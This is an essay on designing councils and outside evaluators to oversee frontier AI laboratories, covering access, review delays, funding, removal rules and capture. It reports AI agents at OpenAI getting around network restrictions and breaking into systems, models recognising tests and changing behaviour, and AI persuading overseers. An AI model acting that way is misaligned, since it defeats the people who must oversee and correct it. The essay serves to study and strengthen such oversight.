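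This division of labor works better if the council speaks first. Before anyone runs a test, members could say which harms matter most, what kinds of criminals the engineers should plan for, and who should get the benefit of the doubt. The engineers could then design tests to match and report the results as ranges. Members would still need someone to tell them when a choice that looks technical is partly moral, and the person best placed to notice usually works for the laboratory.

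### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A council would depend less on the laboratory's staff if independent specialists worked alongside them. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's first step was for each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to making this access permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access (Outlook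 India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. It first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. This was an odd choice for an independent role because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the two companies already ran a joint business group. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators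 get weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement before Altman's promise. For three weeks that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

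On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models might covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat. They may have a grievance, but they also know how much access employees have. OpenAI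 presents the agreements as a first phase and says that such assessments have no standard method yet.

These details determine what a council would hear. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had dropped an inconvenient test, Apollo would not be allowed to publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. A bishop on the council would then know that something was missing, but not what.

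Six METR evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His business gives him some reason to favour larger inspections, but Anthropic does have nearly 900 employees for each evaluator.

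The most important criticism is that evaluators can look and warn but not stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares them with bank supervisors, whom Anthropic has cited as a model. Banks take a supervisor's questions more seriously because they know an order can follow. The paper therefore proposes giving evaluators the power to halt certain actions, and changing who pays and protects them. Amodei himself has accepted that someone outside the companies needs such a power. The Decoder reported that in June he called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

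*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do so. Without control, they may create an illusion of safety while taking the blame for harm they couldn't prevent. METR's staff at Anthropic may have the understanding but lack the control. A council with binding power would have the control but lack the understanding. Combining the council with specialists could work, but the council would then be obeying people whose judgment it couldn't check without a second group of specialists.

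### Whether the specialists can keep up

Even good specialists may find a model too capable to assess. Rost argues that most oversight assumes "cognitive comparability", meaning that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. He scores six arrangements, from American sentencing software to the voluntary promises of AI laboratories, on six requirements drawn from political theory, and examines whether they do worse as the systems become more capable than their overseers. This does not directly measure whether overseers can evaluate the systems.

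One of the six is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release. Rost rates it as follows:

- Adequate on accountability, and on whether the right level of government is in charge.
- Strained on legitimacy, on affected people's power to contest decisions, and on resilience, partly because no legislation established it.
- Failing on corrigibility, the power to correct or halt a system, because laboratories cooperate voluntarily and it cannot block a release.

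The failing grade reflects badly on British oversight, but it is weak evidence that models have become too advanced for their evaluators to assess. Parliament could give the institute the power to block releases at any time, and as Rost notes, a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. Rost also cites the institute's finding that models can complete cybersecurity tasks that would require a professional with over ten years' experience. This suggests the institute needs very good staff, but it could hire people with that experience.

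Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is a better reason for concern. Rost cites research in which they did this with nearly 80% accuracy, and says that they adjust their behaviour accordingly. In the hospital example, the model might have broken in only six times because it recognised the copy of the network as a test. Giving evaluators more documents would not fix this. Although tests can show that a model has an ability, they cannot prove that it lacks one. Inspecting nuclear sites is easier because uranium does not react to being measured.

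Rost is cautious about the overall pattern because he devised the framework and did all the scoring himself, and other raters might disagree. The arrangements for the most capable models also tend to be the newest and weakest, so six cases can't show whether the models' capability or the arrangements themselves explain the pattern. American regulation of AI medical devices had fewer weak scores than the oversight of much simpler sentencing software, which suggests that a well-designed institution can make up for some of the difficulty.

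### Time to build and time to check

A correct judgement is of little use if the council reaches it after the AI system is released. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A council that meets every three months would also be too slow.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish two figures for each new generation of model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review it defined in advance. They avoid calling this "time to understand" because a review can end without people fully understanding the model.

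If a laboratory builds a new model every four months and one team needs six months to check each, the checks fall further behind with every model. The first check ends six months after its model is ready. The second model waits two months for the team to become free, so its check ends eight months after it is ready, and the third model's check ends ten months after. A second team would stop the queue from growing, but each check would still take six months, so the laboratory would have a newer model before it knew what was wrong with the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings of this kind "review debt".

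Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish a rule stating what reviewers must finish before the next major step. Building and review times would serve as a warning that the rule is coming under pressure. They don't claim that review must always be faster than building, or that danger begins when the two times are equal. A short review can be excellent and a long one useless. A laboratory could also distort the figures by starting to count building time late or defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have an independent supervisor measure both times, but they admit that rules only shift discretion to defining and measuring the trigger.

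Their main example is the OpenAI incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without any person directing the individual steps. The UN's scientific panel reported in its September brief that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Those engineers had technical training and full access, and a council would have learned of it even later. One incident cannot show how long such delays usually last, and the signs in May probably look clearer now than they did then. But it does show why it is worth recording both when the first warning appeared and when somebody understood it.

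Published reviews of AI companies also take time. METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The evaluation was done in time for the new model's release, but the outside reviews of the company's broader argument about risk were not.

A council could have a deadline, as Iran's Guardian Council does, after which its silence counts as approval. But the laboratory would then benefit from sending its documents late.

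### Persuading the council

The laboratory might also give the council all the evidence on time but persuade it, perhaps through a briefing, to draw the wrong conclusion. An AI system could write that briefing or answer members' questions about it. Earlier experiments on framing suggested that wording alone can change people's moral judgements. More recent research has examined how persuasive AI systems can be in conversation.

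*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

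The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters returned and still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

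The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how accurate the partner's claims were.

Among participants who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. We can use these rates to roughly estimate what AI persuasion could do to a small council. Suppose seven of the nine members oppose releasing the hospital model, so the laboratory needs to convert three for a majority. If each opponent independently has a 48% chance of switching, the laboratory succeeds 74% of the time. At 30%, a typical rate for the human persuaders, it succeeds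 35% of the time.

Real council members would probably be harder to persuade. The participants were volunteers from online surveys who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. Council members could take weeks, question opponents and consult each other. Many would also start with firmer views than a survey participant has about a policy chosen by debaters. The study tested conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about written briefings. It also did not test whether a model would try to influence the people deciding on its release.

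Knowing more about the issue offered only modest protection, however. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Among the people whom the researchers could re-survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but it would not help the council, because the laboratory needs the council's members to agree only on the day they vote, and a model that others have copied may be impossible to recall.

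The study suggests some fairly easy safeguards. The council could limit the length of briefings, ban private conversations with the laboratory's AI systems, and have a critic with the same access write a reply. Members could record their views before the briefing, so that anyone who changed her mind would have to say which evidence changed it.

Each safeguard has a weakness. A page limit reduces the number of claims but gives the laboratory a reason to choose only the favourable ones. The critic may be less skilled than the laboratory's writers, or may use AI to exaggerate in the other direction. Fact-checking a sample of claims can miss the false ones. If four of the 37 claims in a briefing are false and the council's staff check five at random, they have only a 46% chance of finding at least one. Checking ten raises the chance to 73% but takes twice the work.

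The council could also wait a week between the last briefing and the vote. Members would have time to check more claims, and some of the effect of a persuasive conversation might wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how much of it fades in a week. The hospital model is due for release next month, so the council would not have time for many such pauses.

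## Who pays, removes and answers for the overseers

Suppose the laboratory does win the council over, and five of the nine members approve a release they should have opposed. Somebody outside the council ought to be able to demand an explanation and, if the explanation is bad enough, replace them. But whoever has that power could also use it to remove members who stand up to a laboratory. Similarly, a minister who can cut the council's budget for laziness could cut it even when the council is doing its job well. If nobody has these powers, the council is safe from such pressure, but nobody can correct it.

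### Explanations and consequences

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament, in which the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. Bovens argues that an actor who explains its conduct without facing possible consequences is only supplying information. He also separates accountability from transparency, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it. A council could therefore be transparent by publishing a long report every year and still not be accountable to anyone.

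Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, expose waste but usually leave parliament to act on it. Consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and an unelected council would face mostly this kind.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) lists seven mechanisms that hold powerful organisations to account across borders. Some need a superior or a founder, which a self-appointed council would not have.

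| Mechanism | Who applies it | Whether it reaches a self-appointed council |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | An organisation's leaders, to their subordinates | Only its staff |
| Supervisory | States, to bodies they oversee | No, unless a government gives it a mandate |
| Fiscal | Funders | Yes |
| Legal | Courts | Partly, for example through libel law |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Hardly, because it sells nothing |
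| Peer | Similar organisations | Yes, if other watchdogs check its work |
| Public reputation | The public and peers | Yes |

If laboratories fund the council, the companies it oversees hold the strongest control in this table. Reputation is a weaker control, and Grant and Keohane judge that the constraints on non-governmental organisations weaken as the organisations grow stronger. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an oil storage platform, the Brent Spar, and greatly overstated how much oil was inside. Greenpeace apologised, but Shell had already abandoned the plan. A council of Nobel laureates could probably survive several such mistakes.

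### Who pays

Enron's fees in 2000 were less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The firm could have afforded to lose the client, but the partners who handled the account had much more at stake. In 2001 Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off the account.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of how often clients corrupt their auditors than a single scandal can. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports two years of work with the state's pollution regulator. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their licences. Even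 so, 29% of audits under the ordinary system falsely reported a reading within the legal limit.

For about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one.

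Duflo and colleagues made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much the pool achieved by itself. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that companies have compromised auditors by selecting and employing them as well as by paying them. A pool deals only with payment. A council's work would also be harder to check, because a technician can repeat a smoke measurement, but no instrument can show whether the council was right to let a laboratory expose hospitals to a small risk.

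Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron collapsed, and the board has relied on pooled funding for more than 20 years. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on companies whose accounts its registered firms must audit, according to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its share. However, the SEC appoints the board's members and must approve the fee and the budget.

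In July 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out Erica Williams, the chair of the PCAOB. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that her permanent successor is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms the board inspects. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports that the board's 2026 budget fell by 9.4%, with a 52% pay cut for the chair and 42% for the other members. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*, the new leaders will probably reflect more of the auditing profession's views.

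Atkins has a reasonable defence. The chair's old salary works out at about $670,000, and a newly elected government may want different priorities. His predecessors under Presidents Biden and Trump also replaced the whole board. CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026) quotes a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors calling this almost "a rite of passage". But the pool only moved control of the money from the companies to the SEC. That would be a poor exchange for an AI council if the government was racing a foreign rival and wanted its laboratories to work faster.

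### Terms, removal and later jobs

Long terms make it slower to take over a council through appointments. If a government fills one of nine seats each year, for nine-year terms, it needs five years to appoint a majority. With three-year terms and three appointments a year, it needs two years. But long terms also make bad appointments last longer, and a member chosen in 2017 for her knowledge of AI would have had to relearn most of the subject by now.

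Staggered terms protect a council only if members can finish them. PCAOB members serve staggered terms, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, but the SEC put new members in four of the board's five seats in a single round of appointments. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2010.

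The possibility of reappointment gives members a reason to please whoever grants it. Germany's constitutional court avoids this by giving its judges a single term of up to 12 years. But a council with single terms loses members just when they have become good at the work, and a member who can't be reappointed may start thinking about how to please her next employer.

Later employment can corrupt an overseer even when its other rules are sound. Anthropic hired one of its own trustees in 2026, though nothing suggests he had been lenient. But between 2015 and 2017, people who had moved from the PCAOB to the audit firm KPMG helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this. Barring council members from working for a laboratory for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation, but the council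 might have to pay them during the ban to attract good candidates.

Rules on conflicts of interest usually cover share ownership first. A strict version would also exclude anyone who had ever worked for a laboratory, but that would rule out most of the people who understand its tests. Congress chose a compromise for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board by reserving exactly two of its five seats for accountants. No rule can easily deal with a member who owns no shares but has admired a laboratory's founder for years.

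Rules for removing council members are hard to design. If only misconduct justifies dismissal, a member who has sincerely come to see everything the laboratory's way keeps her seat, because she has done nothing improper. But anyone who can dismiss members without giving a reason can influence every vote.

American law has moved towards letting the president dismiss officials without a reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably do the same to members of dozens of similar agencies. On the same day the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history. A new federal council that gave orders to laboratories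 would have no such history. The ruling threatens a purely advisory council less, because the court was concerned with agencies that exercise executive power.

### Reasons, appeals, overrides and expiry

Published reasons let outsiders see whether a council treats two laboratories alike. Signed dissents show which members disagreed, but they also let a laboratory or government identify members to punish. Judges at the European Court of Justice have renewable terms, but the court publishes no dissents, which gives the judges some protection from the governments that reappoint them. The legal scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that an international court can have at most two of three things: independent judges, judges whom governments can decline to reappoint, and published individual votes. If they are right, a council that wants signed opinions from independent members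 should not allow reappointment.

An appeal gives a laboratory some protection against a biased or careless order. If the order is suspended during the appeal, the laboratory can release its model before the court rules. If the order stays in force, the council can do a good deal of harm to an innocent company just by being slow. A short legal deadline reduces both problems, though judges may then defer to the council because they have no time to learn the subject.

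An override lets elected politicians reverse the council's decision. Canada's constitution has a useful version. It lets a legislature set aside certain rights for five years at a time, so the legislature must revisit the question. But Quebec's government inserted this override into every law it passed between 1982 and 1985. If politicians could overrule the council that easily, they might have little need to persuade it.

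An expiry date forces a legislature to decide whether a body still deserves to exist. The American law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, lapsed in 1999 after both parties had come to resent the investigations. Some of the complaints were fair, but letting such a law lapse ends good investigations along with bad ones, and nobody has to vote against them. A council facing a renewal vote in a year would also have a strong reason not to offend legislators.

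### A council that judges answers

*Who Can Say No?* contains the most detailed recent design, an independent body that would judge what laboratories and investors say about control of AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to state publicly who can stop a system, who outside the organisation checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. The body would pass an answer that gave a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody had used or tested. It would also pass an honest statement that nobody had used or tested the stop.

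The body would have no power to stop anything and would not inspect models. It would publish each answer and its own judgement, with the organisation's reply beside them. It would issue no ratings or certificates, which would make it harder for a laboratory to use a favourable judgement as advertising.

The plan calls for five to seven members, with one seat each reserved for AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. Members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. The plan does not say who would appoint members or whether they could serve again.

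A levy on the participating laboratories and investors would fund the body, with no contributor providing more than 20%. The body would also need two years of committed funding before its first judgement, so that an angry contributor could not bankrupt it immediately. But the cap does not limit a group of contributors with the same interest. Four laboratories and a fund that owned shares in all of them could each provide 20%, and all the money would then come from contributors who might gain from lenient judgements. The levy is also voluntary, so a laboratory can stop paying by leaving, whereas a company listed in the United States cannot opt out of the PCAOB's fee.

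The removal rule works well against a captured minority. If laboratories have won over three of seven members, the four honest members can remove any of the three, because four is a majority of the other six.

If the laboratories have won over four members, the same rule protects those four. The three honest members cannot remove any of them, since three votes out of six are not a majority, but the four can remove the honest members one at a time. Nobody outside the body can intervene. Waiting for the three-year terms to end helps only if someone else chooses the successors.

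Outsiders could ignore a captured body or stop funding it. Under the plan, the body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, but a captured body would easily attract laboratories.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no last checker, only the next one", and propose that the body publish its own funding, decisions and mistakes. By Bovens's definition this is transparency, and accountability would also require someone able to impose consequences on the body.

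The gap is tolerable while the body only comments on published answers. But the paper also describes a later stage in which the body would manage the fund that pays supervisors inside laboratories, receive disputes that a laboratory's board had not settled, and have sole power to extend an emergency stop. It would need a different removal rule before taking on any of these roles.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might benefit if laboratories adopted the plan. That is a reason to look for weaknesses in the design, but the weaknesses described here don't depend on who proposed it.

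### The council as a prize

A laboratory has little reason to capture a council whose opinions it can ignore, but a strong reason to capture one that can halt a rival's training run. Suppose that winning over one member takes 2 units of favours and risk of exposure, so winning over five of the nine takes 10. A favourable opinion worth 3 units would not justify the attempt, but a delay to the rival worth 50 would. The council's safeguards would have to raise the 2 units per member to more than 10 before the attempt stopped being worthwhile.

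Governments would have more to gain than companies from controlling the council, since it could let them control another country's AI industry. Council members could also gain by expanding their own powers, as Iran's Guardian Council did with its power over elections.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make it much easier for a few people to seize power. Coups have usually needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to help, and AI systems could replace them. The researchers worry about systems that obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei listed AI companies among those who might seize power with AI, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

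A strong council could stop any laboratory from keeping advanced AI for a faction, but it could also cause this problem. If the council halted every laboratory except the one it thought safest, that laboratory would have sole access to the most advanced models, and whoever controlled five of the council's votes would have chosen it.

Capturing several bodies would be harder than capturing one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. If a single council decides everything, there is a 10% chance that it is captured and approves a dangerous release. If three bodies must all approve, the chance that all three are captured is only 0.1%, but there is a 27% chance that at least one is captured and can block a harmless release to help a rival. If two approvals out of three are enough, there is a 2.8% chance that captured bodies have the two votes needed to approve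 a dangerous release or block a harmless one.

These figures depend on the bodies failing independently. An auditor, a board of directors and credit-rating agencies all watched Enron, yet the agencies still rated its debt as safe enough for cautious investors four days before it went bankrupt. All of them had relied on much the same accounts. Three AI councils that relied on the same laboratory's report could also fail together.

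It would be better to give the bodies different jobs and different sources of information. Evaluators could inspect the laboratory, the council could judge what they found, and a court or legislature could decide whether a pause should continue. This would be slower than a single council, and each body might wait for another to act, so each would need a deadline.

### Two councils

The controls should depend on what the council can do. In the designs below, the advisory council is a private foundation, and the binding council gets its powers from a statute. The numbers are starting points, and nobody has tested either combination.

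| Control | Advisory council | Binding council |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Publishes opinions on laboratories' conduct | Can pause a training run or release for 30 days if the laboratory has broken a published safety rule |
| Funding | Six years' money in advance, with no source above 20% and less than half from people with a financial interest in AI | A compulsory levy that the statute fixes for six years |
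| Length of term | Six years, staggered | Nine years, with one new member a year |
| Reappointment | None | None |
| Removal | An outside panel of retired judges, for misconduct or neglect | A court, for misconduct or neglect |
| Conflicts of interest | No shares in AI companies, and a public register of other interests | The same, for senior staff as well |
| Later employment | Two years before working for a laboratory | Three years, with pay |
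| Reasons and dissents | Signed and published, with the laboratory's reply | The same, with a judge reviewing anything withheld for security |
| Appeal | A right to have factual errors corrected | A court ruling within ten days, while the pause continues |
| Outside override | Unnecessary, since anyone may ignore an opinion | A recorded vote of the legislature, with published reasons |
| Expiry | Closes after six years unless an outside review supports renewal | Powers lapse after six years unless the legislature renews them |

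The advisory council is most vulnerable when its first budget ends after six years, because funders who disliked its opinions could let it close, whatever the review recommended. A six-year budget is still much better than a yearly grant, because a member could criticise a funder early in her term without putting her colleagues' salaries at risk. An outside panel of judges also closes the gap in Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan, because the panel could remove a majority that had stopped doing its job. It could not remove members merely for being too trusting.

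The binding council is subject to more controls because people cannot ignore its mistakes. It could not renew its own pause, so a laboratory that captured it could halt a rival for only 30 days. It should also have to explain decisions not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

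In the United States, members of a federal council would probably lose their protection against removal, because a body that can pause a company's work looks a lot like an agency exercising executive power. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with rules on how agencies decide, such as a quorum or a supermajority vote. If a pause needed six votes out of nine, a president would have to replace more members to get a disfavoured laboratory paused. But a president who wanted no pauses could dismiss four members and leave their seats empty.
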